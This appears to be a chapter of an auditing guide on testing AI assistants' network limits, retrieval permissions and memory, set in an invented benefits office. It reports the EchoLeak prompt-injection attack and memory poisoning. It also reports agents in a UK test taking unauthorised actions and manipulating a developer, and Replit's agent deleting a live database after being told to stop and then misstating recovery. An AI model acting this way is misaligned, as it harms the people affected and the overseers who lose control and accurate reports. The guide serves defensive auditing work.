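Data can leave a system through name lookups, a route that is easy to overlook. Before a program connects to a website, it requests the site's numeric address from a name server. If the local server doesn't have the address, it forwards the request until it reaches a server that the site's owner controls or pays for. A program can put a few characters of data into the name itself, so the domain's owner receives them with the request. Even if the firewall then blocks the connection, the data has already left. The usual protection is to answer lookups only for approved names.

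A *third-party connector* is a service run by another company that links the assistant to a tool such as a calendar or translator. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a common format through which agents find and call tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published in this format between November 2024 and February 2026. The benefits office can monitor traffic to a connector at its firewall, but anything the connector does next happens on another company's network. An auditor has to rely on the contract and the supplier's own records for the rest of the path, and say so in the report.

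Even with a perfect list, data can leak through the approved addresses, because the rule checks only where the data goes, not what it contains or whose account receives it. If the office approves a file-sharing site, an attacker can open an account there to receive the data. A request that appears only to fetch a page can also carry data in the page's address. In the GitHub attack, the agent published the private material on GitHub itself, which it needed to reach to do its job. For such sites, the office needs a further limit, such as allowing downloads but not uploads, or allowing uploads only to the city's own account.

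### Testing from the inside

To find out what a firewall blocks, the auditor needs to send traffic from where the agent's tools run, under the same account and by the same route. The firewall's settings show only what somebody meant to block, and a test from the auditor's own laptop may pass through a different firewall.

With the office's written permission, the auditor sets up a server and a domain outside the city's network, neither of them on the approved list. From inside the assistant's environment, the auditor tries to send the server a harmless made-up phrase. They try by name and by numeric address, and over both IPv4 and IPv6, because some rules cover only one of each pair. They also look up a unique name under their own domain, then repeat these attempts through every connector and every tool that can fetch a page or send a message.

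A request may leave the sandbox and still produce an error message there if the reply can't get back. The auditor should therefore check the outside server's log for the test phrase and the name server's log for the lookup. The auditor also needs to reach one approved address by the same method. If that fails too, the test program may be broken, and a list of blocked attempts would not show that the network restrictions work.

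Recent cases at AI laboratories show why a written description of the network isn't enough. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and it was connected to the open internet. To look for other cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found nothing else as serious. Trying to reach an outside server before the tests began would have taken much less work than this search.

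### The UK test with the internet switched on

In July 2026, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had a different problem in a test where it had allowed its agents internet access. It had also switched off some of the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure what the models could do. AISI stresses that the public doesn't get models under these conditions.

In 10 of 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI totals quoted in Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. These totals don't show how much more likely one model was to do this than another, because that depends on how many runs each model had. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to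 a real open-source project and tried to manipulate people into accepting it. The developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, up to three days after it began, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began looking at the agent's activity within minutes and stopped the related tests.

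The operators had allowed open internet access, so a test of whether the network settings worked as intended would have passed. The fault was in the design, which let agents with hacking tasks reach the whole internet when they needed, at most, a few parts of it. A list of approved addresses could have blocked Tor. If the exercise required downloads from the site that hosted the project, the list would have been less useful against the malicious code, and the institute would have needed a rule that allowed downloads from that site but not contributions to it. iTnews reports that AISI is adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring to future tests.

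### The database that Replit's agent deleted

A year earlier, in July 2025, an agent had done serious damage without leaving the systems it was meant to use. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. By Lemkin's account, he told the agent to make no more changes, and it then deleted the application's live database. Its output also included the incorrect claim that he couldn't restore the data.

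Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and wrote that this should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

The decisive setting here was write access to the live database. Network rules would have made no difference, because the agent needed a database for its work and had only the live one. Lemkin's order to stop making changes was only an instruction in text, and the agent's credential still allowed deletion. If the agent had been using a separate development database, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

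An auditor can check for this fault in any office in a few minutes. They add a made-up record to the live database and try to delete it with the credential that the agent uses in development. If the record disappears, the development and live environments aren't separate, even if the diagram shows that they are. Agents can also be wrong about backups, so the auditor should then ask the office to restore the record and time how long it takes.

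## How are data and retrieval tested?

Limits on tools and networks do not cover much of what a model reads, because that material comes from a search index. The index holds copies of documents. A copy can lose the original's permissions, and it may stay in the index after someone corrects or deletes the original. An auditor therefore has to test the index separately from the case database, even when both hold the same letter.

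### How a document reaches the model

Suppose a claimant sends the benefits office a four-page doctor's report to support a housing claim. Only the housing team is allowed to open it.

A program collects the report, along with letters and guidance pages, from a list of folders. If the list includes an old shared drive, the program will also collect last year's guidance and an unapproved draft. Documents in a folder missing from the list will never reach the model.

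The program then splits the report into short passages. If the permission label is attached to the file and the program copies only the text, the label is lost and anyone can find the passages. Splitting can also separate a rule from its exception.

The system then indexes the documents. According to *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), it turns each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the embeddings in a *vector database*. The index reflects the documents as they were when the indexing program last ran, so later changes to the documents don't appear in it until the program runs again.

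When a caseworker asks a question, the system turns it into an embedding as well and picks the passages with the most similar embeddings. It may also search for keywords. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) recommends combining the two because they fail in different cases. Searching by meaning can find passages that are worded differently from the question, while keyword search finds exact matches, such as a form number. The system can still miss the right passage if, for example, it ranks 21st and the system takes only 20.

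A filter should remove passages that the caseworker isn't allowed to read. The system then adds the remaining passages to the model's input, along with her question. Permission checks alone don't prevent prompt injection, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, because the planted text may be in a document she is allowed to read.

### Checking permission before the model reads

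A search ranks passages by how well they match the question, and the best match may be confidential. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested an index shared by several *tenants*, which are separate organisations or departments using the same system. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the test queries returned another tenant's data. Checking permissions at the retrieval stage eliminated the leakage.

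The check has to come before the text reaches the model, because the model may leak anything in its input. Arceo and Narsing design their system on this assumption.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to apply the check, using the example of a claims officer who is allowed to see claim 4471 but not claim 4472.

- *Labels on each passage* let the database search only what the officer may read. When the access policy changes, somebody has to update the label on every affected passage.
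- *Separate collections* give the strongest isolation, since a search in one collection cannot return anything from another. Each extra collection adds storage and work.
- *Filtering after the search* is the easiest to build and the weakest. The database has already handed over the forbidden passage, and only the filter keeps it from the model.

The benefits office could keep fraud files in a separate collection and use labels for everything else.

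Evidence on late filtering is mixed. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and cites one in which late filtering still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of ordinary queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested stored memories instead of documents. With no permission check, 82% of the model's inputs contained something forbidden. When the system checked permission before ranking, none of 200,000 inputs did, and the search found permitted items just as well. The late filter in the same experiment also let nothing forbidden through. Late filtering can evidently work, but one bug in the filter can expose whatever the search returned.

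Filtering after the search can also make answers worse. If the search picks 20 passages and the filter removes 15, the model gets only five, even if the index holds many others that the caseworker is allowed to read. For this reason, Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

### When several people read the answer

Suppose a couple with a joint housing claim separate, and the woman gives the office her new address in confidence. The man then writes to ask about the claim. The caseworker is allowed to read the address, so the search may retrieve it, and the assistant may put it in the reply to the man even though every check on the caseworker's permissions worked correctly.

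*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes *participant-aware access control* to prevent this. Retrieved text may enter the model's input only if everyone involved in the exchange is allowed to read it. When Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, the system leaves out anything Bob isn't allowed to see, unless Alice explicitly agrees to share it. If the reply also goes to Charlie, the system checks his permissions too.

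Alice's review of the draft is not enough, because a hidden instruction in Bob's email could make the assistant work a confidential figure into an ordinary-looking sentence, and she may approve it without recognising the leak. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes a similar gap in shared workspaces, where an agent checks permission when it retrieves something but nothing checks who will see the output. If a caseworker questions the assistant in a team chat, for example, the whole team can read the answer.

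The benefits office would have to adapt the rule. Claimants have no accounts on the document system, so a literal version would block even the published earnings rules. The office would have to define what a claimant may read, perhaps the published rules and most of their own file. A caseworker may also need a fraud note to decide a claim, although the claimant must not see it. She could read the note in one session and have the assistant draft the letter to the claimant in another that never retrieves the note.

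Bhatt and colleagues support the rule with an argument and a worked attack, but report no measurements of its performance. They also acknowledge that permission lists change and can be wrong. The argument is still convincing, because a passage that never enters the input can't appear in the reply, however somebody disguises the request.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they named EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee one email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could then send confidential material out of the organisation without the employee clicking anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finalised its fix in May and Aim Labs published its findings on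 11 June. Microsoft classed the flaw as "AI command injection" and rated it critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own side, so customers did not have to do anything.

*EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, describes how the attack got past several safeguards in sequence, including a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and a measure that removed links. Willison (2025) blames the combination of private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's rule forbids a similar combination.

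An ordinary test of document permissions would probably have missed EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the confidential files. Checking a reply's recipients might not have helped either, since the attack did not depend on the employee writing back. The auditor needs a separate test of whether outside text can influence what the assistant does with private text. In the benefits office, the auditor could write a letter from a made-up claimant requesting a harmless invented code from another file. The auditor would then look for that code in the draft, in any tool calls and on the outside server used for the network test.

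### Exact rules and learned filters

An exact rule compares a label with an account and gives the same result every time. A learned filter uses a trained model to judge whether a request or an answer suits the user's role.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) is often cited as evidence for exact rules. Budigi and Sirigiri tested two versions of a system with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. One version searched first and then applied the tenant rule in application code, while the other did both in a single database query. Over 1,000 queries, leakage between tenants was 0.2% in the first version and zero in the second. Liu and colleagues cite this result when they contrast exact rules with learned filters, but the test compared two places to apply an exact rule and included no learned filter.

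The 0.2% is two of 1,000 queries, in a simulation that deliberately included the kind of bug programmers make in filters. Even if the true rate were still 0.2%, a run of 1,000 queries would show no leaks about 14% of the time. The better argument for the database is that it can apply the rule before it returns anything. But the paper's example query has the tenant condition written into it, and a programmer could forget that line. An auditor should look for *row-level security*, a rule that the database itself adds to every query.

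Exact rules can also have gaps. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a booking system with a correct tenant rule on its reservations table but none on the linked customers table. A query that joined the two tables disclosed guests' names and contact details to the wrong tenant. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that a database can reveal hidden records indirectly if it filters results only after running a query. For example, the time a query takes can depend on records that the user never sees.

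Some retrieval systems follow links from one document to others that mention the same person or company. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, tested one that checked permission during the search but not when following links. About 95% of 500 ordinary queries on a made-up company's documents retrieved something the user was not authorised to see. The rate was about 70% on a collection of real company emails and 9% on financial filings, where documents had fewer names in common. Checking permission again at every link stopped all the measured leakage. Without that check, a search in the benefits office could find one claimant's tenancy letter, follow the landlord's name and return another tenant's file.

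That check depends on the labels being correct. Thornton reports that it still worked with up to 5% of labels wrong, but Liu and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that such defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are corrupted. An auditor should not treat 5% as a safe allowance. In the office's index, 5% would be 2,500 mislabelled documents. If one of them is a fraud note labelled as public guidance, an exact rule will release it to everybody, and a leakage test that relies on the same label will count the release as correct.

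Missing labels cause a similar problem. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 12.5% of documents had no label and the system treated them as open. It again copied protected text word for word, at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%. Treating unlabelled documents as closed would prevent this, but caseworkers would lose access to some pages they need until somebody labelled them.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that uses a language model to judge questions and answers against a description of the user's role. The documents were 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and a user's role was a type of character, such as a wizard. Of 389 test questions, the filter should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. With its best model, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 91% for one that matched labels exactly and used the same model to write the answers.

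Those accuracy figures understate the difference. The precision and recall Lorenzo and colleagues report imply that ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden requests, while the exact filter let through about five. Both wrongly blocked roughly a quarter of the permitted requests. Some of the exact filter's failures occurred because the model already knew the game and answered without any document. That problem should matter less for a claimant's private file.

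ARBITER used small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, and a stronger model might do better. A learned filter is a poor choice as the only barrier, but it could be useful as a second check after an exact rule, for instance to flag a guidance page open to all staff that describes a real claimant's illness.

### Better models can leak more

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six known attacks that try to copy a document collection by questioning the assistant that uses it. The tests covered fourteen models and four datasets of scientific, medical and financial texts and corporate emails. Each attack could send 200 queries. The main score was the number of different passages an attack recovered, divided by the most it could have recovered with that many queries.

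An attack has to make the search return new passages and then make the model repeat them. Zhang and colleagues found that total leakage was close to the product of the two success rates. Against GPT-5.1 with the corporate emails, for example, one attack reached 87.0% of the possible passages and got the model to leak in 84.5% of queries. The product is 73.5%, and the measured leakage was 69.5%.

One attack recovered 88.3% of possible passages from the emails with Gemini 3 Flash but only 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. A different attack recovered 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3, so a system that resists one attack may have little protection against another.

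Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more. The correlation may be causal, because a model that reliably follows a caseworker's instructions may also follow an attacker's. Zhang and colleagues also found that changes which kept answers closer to the retrieved documents could increase leakage. A new model could improve the benefits office's drafts but also make its documents easier to copy, so the auditor should repeat the leakage tests after every upgrade. The study tested older models, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

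Checking permissions before retrieval limits the damage whichever model the office uses. If the search returns only documents the caseworker may read, the model can repeat every word to her without breaking an access rule. She could still copy documents in bulk, but the limit on retrievals per request would slow her down.

### A test with marked documents

To test permissions from end to end, the auditor writes made-up documents, each with a unique phrase and an invented fact. The office adds them through its normal collection program, so they go through the same splitting and indexing as the other documents. The auditor also needs test accounts with different permissions. The table shows which accounts should be able to find each document in the invented office.

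| Marked document | Housing caseworker | Disability caseworker | Fraud investigator | Former employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for all staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doctor's report for the housing team | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fraud note | No | No | Yes | No |
| Letter with no permission label | No | No | No | No |

For each combination, the auditor asks questions that the marked document answers better than any other. The "yes" combinations matter as much as the "no" ones, because if the housing caseworker can't find the doctor's report either, the index may never have received it, and a lack of leaks wouldn't show that the access controls work.

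The auditor checks the search results, the text sent to the model and the final answer. A forbidden passage in the model's input is a failure even if the answer doesn't mention it, because the model might mention it next time.

An auditor who searches only for the unique phrase would miss a leak in different words. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed copied sequences of words from answers. It cut long word-for-word copying to zero, but an automated attacker that adapted its questions to earlier answers recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts from a small model, Qwen3-8B, after one question and 48.3% within three. The test should therefore include follow-up questions, and the auditor should search the answers for the invented fact as well as the phrase.

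Arzanipour and colleagues point out that even the existence of a document can be sensitive. An auditor should use the disability caseworker's account to ask about two made-up claimants, one with a fraud note and one without. If the assistant refuses to answer about the first and finds nothing on the second, the caseworker can tell who is under investigation.

To test how quickly access changes take effect, the auditor moves an account from the housing team to the disability team and times how long it can still find the doctor's report. The auditor then tests shared chats by adding both caseworkers' accounts to one chat and having the housing caseworker ask about the report. Under participant-aware access control, the assistant should not use the report there, because the disability caseworker is not allowed to see it.

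### What zero leaks can prove

If the auditor runs 1,000 tests and finds no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a leak in each test is about 0.3%. This assumes that the tests are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of a leak. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/*n*.

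The office makes 20,000 retrievals a week, so a leak rate of 0.3% would still mean 60 leaks a week, which could affect up to 60 of its 1,000 drafts. To lower the bound to one leak a week, the auditor would need about 60,000 tests without a leak.

A script can send 60,000 queries, but the bound holds only if they are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question about one report are closer to one test than to a thousand. If fraud files account for one retrieval in 200, a random sample of 1,000 retrievals will include about five of them. Zero leaks in five tests is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 45% for those files, so the auditor has to test them separately. If the forbidden document is always the best match, the tests are harsher than normal use and the resulting bound may be too pessimistic.

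When a database applies an exact rule, testing every type of document, account and route to the data is more useful than repeating the same query thousands of times. If the auditor finds one leak, the office should look for its cause instead of reporting a rate of 0.1%, because one missing label could have exposed that document to everybody since it entered the index.

### Source, version and coverage

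Retrieval can return the wrong document even when the caseworker is allowed to read it. *Provenance* is the record of where a document came from, who added it and what has changed since. The office needs this record partly because planted text is hard to recognise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and counted 42 studies of attacks that plant content before retrieval, but only four of defences that protect the document collection itself. They also point out that many later defences look for unusual text, while newer attacks use fluent text that resembles the other documents.

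To test provenance, the auditor can draw 50 documents at random from the index and trace each one to an approved original. If all 50 match, the same calculation as before gives an upper bound of about 6%, so up to 2,900 of the 50,000 documents could still have the wrong source or text. The auditor should also try to add a page using an account that lacks permission to add one. These tests don't make claimants' letters trustworthy. The office must accept letters from strangers, so its records should mark them as outside text.

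*Freshness* means that the index has the current version. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's details and updating its embedding when the two were in separate tables. An office that rebuilds its index every night can have a gap of almost 24 hours, or much longer if the rebuild fails and nobody notices. The auditor can change a number on a marked page, then ask for it every few minutes until the new number appears. The auditor can also check that the old number disappears at the same time, since the index may keep both.

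The newest page isn't always the right one for a claim. If the office publishes April's earnings limit in February, the assistant should not use it for a claim in March. A backdated claim may need last year's limit. Each rule in the index therefore needs the dates it starts and stops applying, as well as its upload date.

A *coverage* test checks whether the search finds every document a claim requires. For each of the office's 300 old test claims, an experienced caseworker lists the documents needed for the decision. Suppose the search misses a necessary document for 30 of them. In 12 cases the document is missing from the index, so the office has to fix the collection program. In the other 18 it is indexed but ranks too low, so the office has to adjust the search. The auditor should search for some rules by form number and others in everyday words. The auditor should also run the searches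 from ordinary caseworkers' accounts, because an overly strict permission filter can hide a document too.

### Whether deleted documents are gone

Suppose the claimant withdraws the doctor's report and the office deletes it from the claim file. Its passages and their embeddings may remain in the index. The database may also do only a *soft deletion*, which marks an entry as deleted and hides it from search results but keeps the data.

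*Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested this in a common type of vector index and found that soft-deleted embeddings could still be turned back into text. Soft deletion did not reduce the work of searching the index, which averaged 672.7 comparisons per search before and after. True deletion lowered the average to 669.9. The attack requires access to the stored index, so a caseworker could not carry it out by questioning the assistant, but someone with a stolen backup might.

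Liu and colleagues report that the recovered text only partly matched the original, scoring 0.207 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Encrypting the embeddings and discarding the key on deletion reduced the score to zero. On clinical notes, the attack scored only 0.009 even without that protection. But the reconstruction tool was poor at medical language and a better one might recover more, so this result doesn't show that the doctor's report would be safe.

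An auditor can test deletion with one of the marked documents. After the office deletes it, the auditor asks for the invented fact again from an account that used to find it. The auditor then has an engineer look for the document's identifier in the stored index, the keyword index, temporary copies and backups, and asks when the office last rebuilt the index from scratch. The assistant may also have copied the fact into its own notes about the claim, and deleting the document from the index would leave those notes unchanged.

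## How is an AI system's memory tested?

An AI system usually writes its own memory, whereas staff choose what goes into a document index. The system often uses a memory entry before anyone has read it. Entries don't change when their source does, so an error or a planted instruction can affect decisions long after its source is gone.

Suppose the invented benefits office ignored overtime pay when checking claimants' earnings, but only until 30 June. In May, a caseworker told the assistant about the rule, and it saved the note "Ignore overtime when checking earnings", without the end date. The office took the guidance page out of the index on 1 July. In August, the assistant was still drafting approvals for people who earned too much.

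### The life of an entry

The system first *writes* an entry. A model picks out what seems worth keeping from a conversation or document and usually rewords it, which is how the end date disappeared. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example involving a payment. An agent reads that a supplier's temporary payment procedure ends on 30 June, saves the procedure without the date, and pays an obsolete account on 13 July.

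The system then *stores* the entry, sometimes in several forms, such as the original conversation, an extracted fact and a summary. It *retrieves* entries that resemble the current question and adds them to the model's input. When new information arrives, it may *update* the entry, merge it with others, or add a second entry that contradicts the first. Some systems *revoke* an outdated entry, marking it as invalid but keeping it, while others *delete* it.

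*Memory poisoning* means getting false or harmful content into memory so that it affects later sessions. An attacker can do this without access to the database if the agent saves text from a document such as a claimant's letter. Chen and colleagues tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model on 310 cases. On average, the harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and later caused the intended harm in 50.3%. The tests started after the content had reached the agent, so they don't measure how often real attackers get that far.

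Deleting a memory entry may leave copies of its contents in summaries. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues gave an agent an invented secret, built a summary that included it, and deleted the original entry. With a small, older model, one question recovered the secret for 68% of 200 made-up users. Matching agents that had never received the secret never produced it. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted entry, recovery fell to zero. They could do this because they had a complete record of each summary's sources, which few offices will have.

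Other memory entries can also reveal a secret without containing it. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 secrets that left related clues. Even after ten further conversation turns chosen by a model were deleted, the secret could be recovered from the remaining clues in 39% to 76% of cases.

### Revoked rules that agents still follow

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) stop using a revoked policy. Each system received an old policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one forbade it. The researchers then asked an ordinary question and had nine models choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

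In the main test, the researchers entered the old policy already marked as revoked. Graphiti returned it anyway, and so did mem0 after they switched off its default filter. Both systems ranked the old policy above the new one every time, and agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). For Graphiti alone, on its default settings, the rate was 44.2%. Langmem and cognee did not keep the revoked policy, so they could not return it. The researchers could not include Zep because its interface has no way to enter a policy as already revoked.

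A caseworker is more likely to mention a rule change in a sentence than to set a revocation mark. When the researchers supplied the change as plain text, mem0, langmem and cognee did not record the revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six, but Zep did not pass the mark on to the application.

A filter that withheld revoked entries from the model reduced the rate of unsafe actions to zero in the main test. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because its input didn't show which policy was outdated. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across models, and the more capable ones did no better.

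The filter stopped working reliably once agents recorded their own decisions. When the researchers saved an agent's unsafe decision in Graphiti as a new entry, later agents made unsafe choices in 72% to 83% of runs with the filter on. The new entry was current, so the filter let it through. Graphiti's normal saving process discarded most of these decisions, which kept the rate between about 8% and 13%. In the benefits office, a note that a claimant "qualifies because overtime doesn't count" could keep the overtime rule in use after the office has revoked it.

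A second AI system is a poor check if it reads the same memory as the first. Without the filter, a reviewing agent repeated the first agent's unsafe choice in 341 of 354 runs (96.3%), even though its question was worded differently and it did not see the first agent's proposal.

### What provenance checks cost

One defence is to record where each entry came from and limit what it can trigger. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, fixes an entry's authority when the system writes it. If an agent summarises a web page, the summary still counts as outside material. It cannot trigger a payment unless two independent trusted sources confirm the details or the user approves that specific payment. Louck reports no successful attacks on eight models and no loss of legitimate work.

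*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such checks more closely. Six models each worked as an office assistant for 60 simulated sessions, repeated five times, with 150 planted items per model. Motwani compared no defence, labels that the model could see, and labels that the software also enforced. In separate runs without planted items, Motwani measured how many requests each model completed correctly without involving the user.

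| Model | Planted items that succeeded: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Completed without the user: no defence | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
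| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

Labels alone were enough for four models, but an office can't assume its next model will follow them. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. The figure rose to 15% with a user who approved half of them.

All six models ended at 86% because of how Motwani designed the work. The 105 requests depended on 15 legitimate facts from outside documents, and each fact required one exchange with the user the first time it was needed. Fifteen is 14% of 105, which leaves 86%. The amount of lost work therefore depends on the number of new outside facts, not the number of requests. This also explains most of the contrast with Louck, which requires a similar confirmation but does not count it as lost work.

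Showing labels without enforcing them was more disruptive for the cautious models. Gemini completed only 70% of requests without involving the user. The software merged the user's answers with older outside entries and labeled the result as outside, so the model asked about the same facts again.

The benefits office would probably need far more confirmations than Motwani's simulated office, since almost every claim brings new facts from a letter or payslip. But caseworkers already check those facts in the draft, so the office would get more from enforcing labels on eligibility rules, which change a few times a year. Motwani's planted texts were simple and the simulated user always had the right answer, so the office won't see exactly the same protection or confirmation work.

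### Tracing a bad decision to an entry

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a harmful output and look for the entries that caused it. They remove one retrieved entry, run the same request again and measure whether the harm disappears. They also check how strongly each entry contradicts others on similar subjects. After putting both results on a common scale, they calculate:

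suspicion score = 0.6 × replay score + 0.4 × contradiction score

The method then deletes the entries with the highest scores. Tan and colleagues tested it on two agents. When 20% of a question-answering agent's entries were planted, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to zero with GPT-4o, from 50% to zero with GPT-4o mini, and from 70% to 10% with DeepSeek. When 15% of a shopping agent's entries were planted, the rate fell from at least 80% to zero with all three models. Deleting the same number of entries at random made little difference.

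Tan and colleagues warn that the method may remove useful memories, but they give no false-positive rate. The question-answering agent recovered correct answers to the questions under attack, so it kept enough good entries for those, but an auditor can't tell how much the clean-up would harm performance elsewhere.

The method failed when planted entries made up about a quarter of the memory. After the clean-up, the attacks still succeeded 40% to 87% of the time, nearly as often as before or slightly more. Replay removes one entry at a time, so if three notes contain the overtime rule, removing any one leaves the draft wrong and all three look harmless. The notes are also consistent with each other, which lowers their contradiction scores. In the benefits office, the auditor could group notes that contain the same rule and remove the group before replaying the claim. Somebody must first notice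 a bad draft, though, and the trace should record which notes the model received.

### Keeping users' memories apart

Memory can leak between users without an attacker. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in which the system extracted a fact about Alice's meeting from her conversation but did not record her as the owner. The software treated entries without an owner as shared, so anyone could read the fact. One line of code fixed this. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that identified the agent making a request but checked only whether the agent belonged to the right organisation, so an agent could open another group's entry by using that entry's identifier. After a fix, all 36 repeat attempts failed.

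Information that isn't secret can also cause harm when the system reuses it for another user. One caseworker's note may be correct for seasonal workers but wrong for other caseworkers' claimants. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which each of the three ways of checking permission on documents also blocked leaks between users' memories. The auditor can adapt the test with marked documents to memory by saving an invented fact from one caseworker's account and trying to retrieve it from another's, including by using the entry's identifier. The auditor repeats the test after the system has summarised and merged its notes, because the owner's name can disappear in the process.

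### Testing the expired overtime rule

Suppose the assistant has 6,000 notes in its memory. The auditor draws 60 at random and traces each to a source and to someone authorized to approve it. A caseworker can approve a preference for short letters, but only the policy team can approve an eligibility rule. If nine notes fail this check, the failure rate for the whole memory is probably between 8% and 26%, or roughly 500 to 1,600 notes.

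That sample would probably miss the overtime rule. If 12 notes contain it, a random sample of 60 has about an 11% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore also search the notes for each rule that ended in the past year, using several wordings.

The auditor next withdraws the rule and checks whether the drafts change. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared systems asked to forget something with identical systems that were not asked. Saleh and colleagues used a comparison system that had never received the secret. The auditor can combine the two designs by using three test copies of the assistant and giving each the same 20 overtime claims in a fresh session. The results here are invented.

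| Test copy | Drafts that ignore overtime, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Never received the rule | 1 |
| Received the rule and kept it | 18 |
| Received the rule, then withdrew it | 7 |

The withdrawal has failed, because seven drafts still ignore overtime, compared with one in the copy that never had the rule. If the second copy had also produced only one such draft, that would mean the assistant had never used the note, and the test would show nothing about withdrawal.

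The auditor should also ask about the rule indirectly and check that unrelated notes survive. Xie and colleagues required both, and none of the six memory systems they tested passed more than 1.5% of requests to forget. The simplest system just saved the request as another entry. The standard was strict, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact failed the request, but many systems also failed plain questions about the fact they were supposed to forget.

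Someone should also read the full drafts. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, the scoring program checked the wrong field and recorded no leaks for two models, although about three-quarters of the replies contained the secret.

The auditor then restarts the assistant and repeats the claims, in case the restart reloads an old file. Finally, the office restores a backup from June in a test environment. This will also restore the rule unless the office keeps a list of withdrawals and reapplies them before anyone uses the system.

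### What to remove and what to keep

An office that deletes every doubtful note may lose good ones it needs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, systems removed the harmful content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they did so without losing any required good memory in only 56.1%. With the same memory system and model, one agent program achieved such a clean repair in 93% of cases and another in 24%, so the benefits office has to test its own combination of memory system, model and agent program.

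Withholding a doubtful note from decisions until somebody confirms it is usually better than deleting it, because if the note is correct, the office only has to ask a question and doesn't lose the fact. The overtime rule doesn't need this caution, since the policy team can confirm its end date in a minute. The office could also stop the assistant from saving eligibility rules and have it look them up in the index, where each rule should have its dates.

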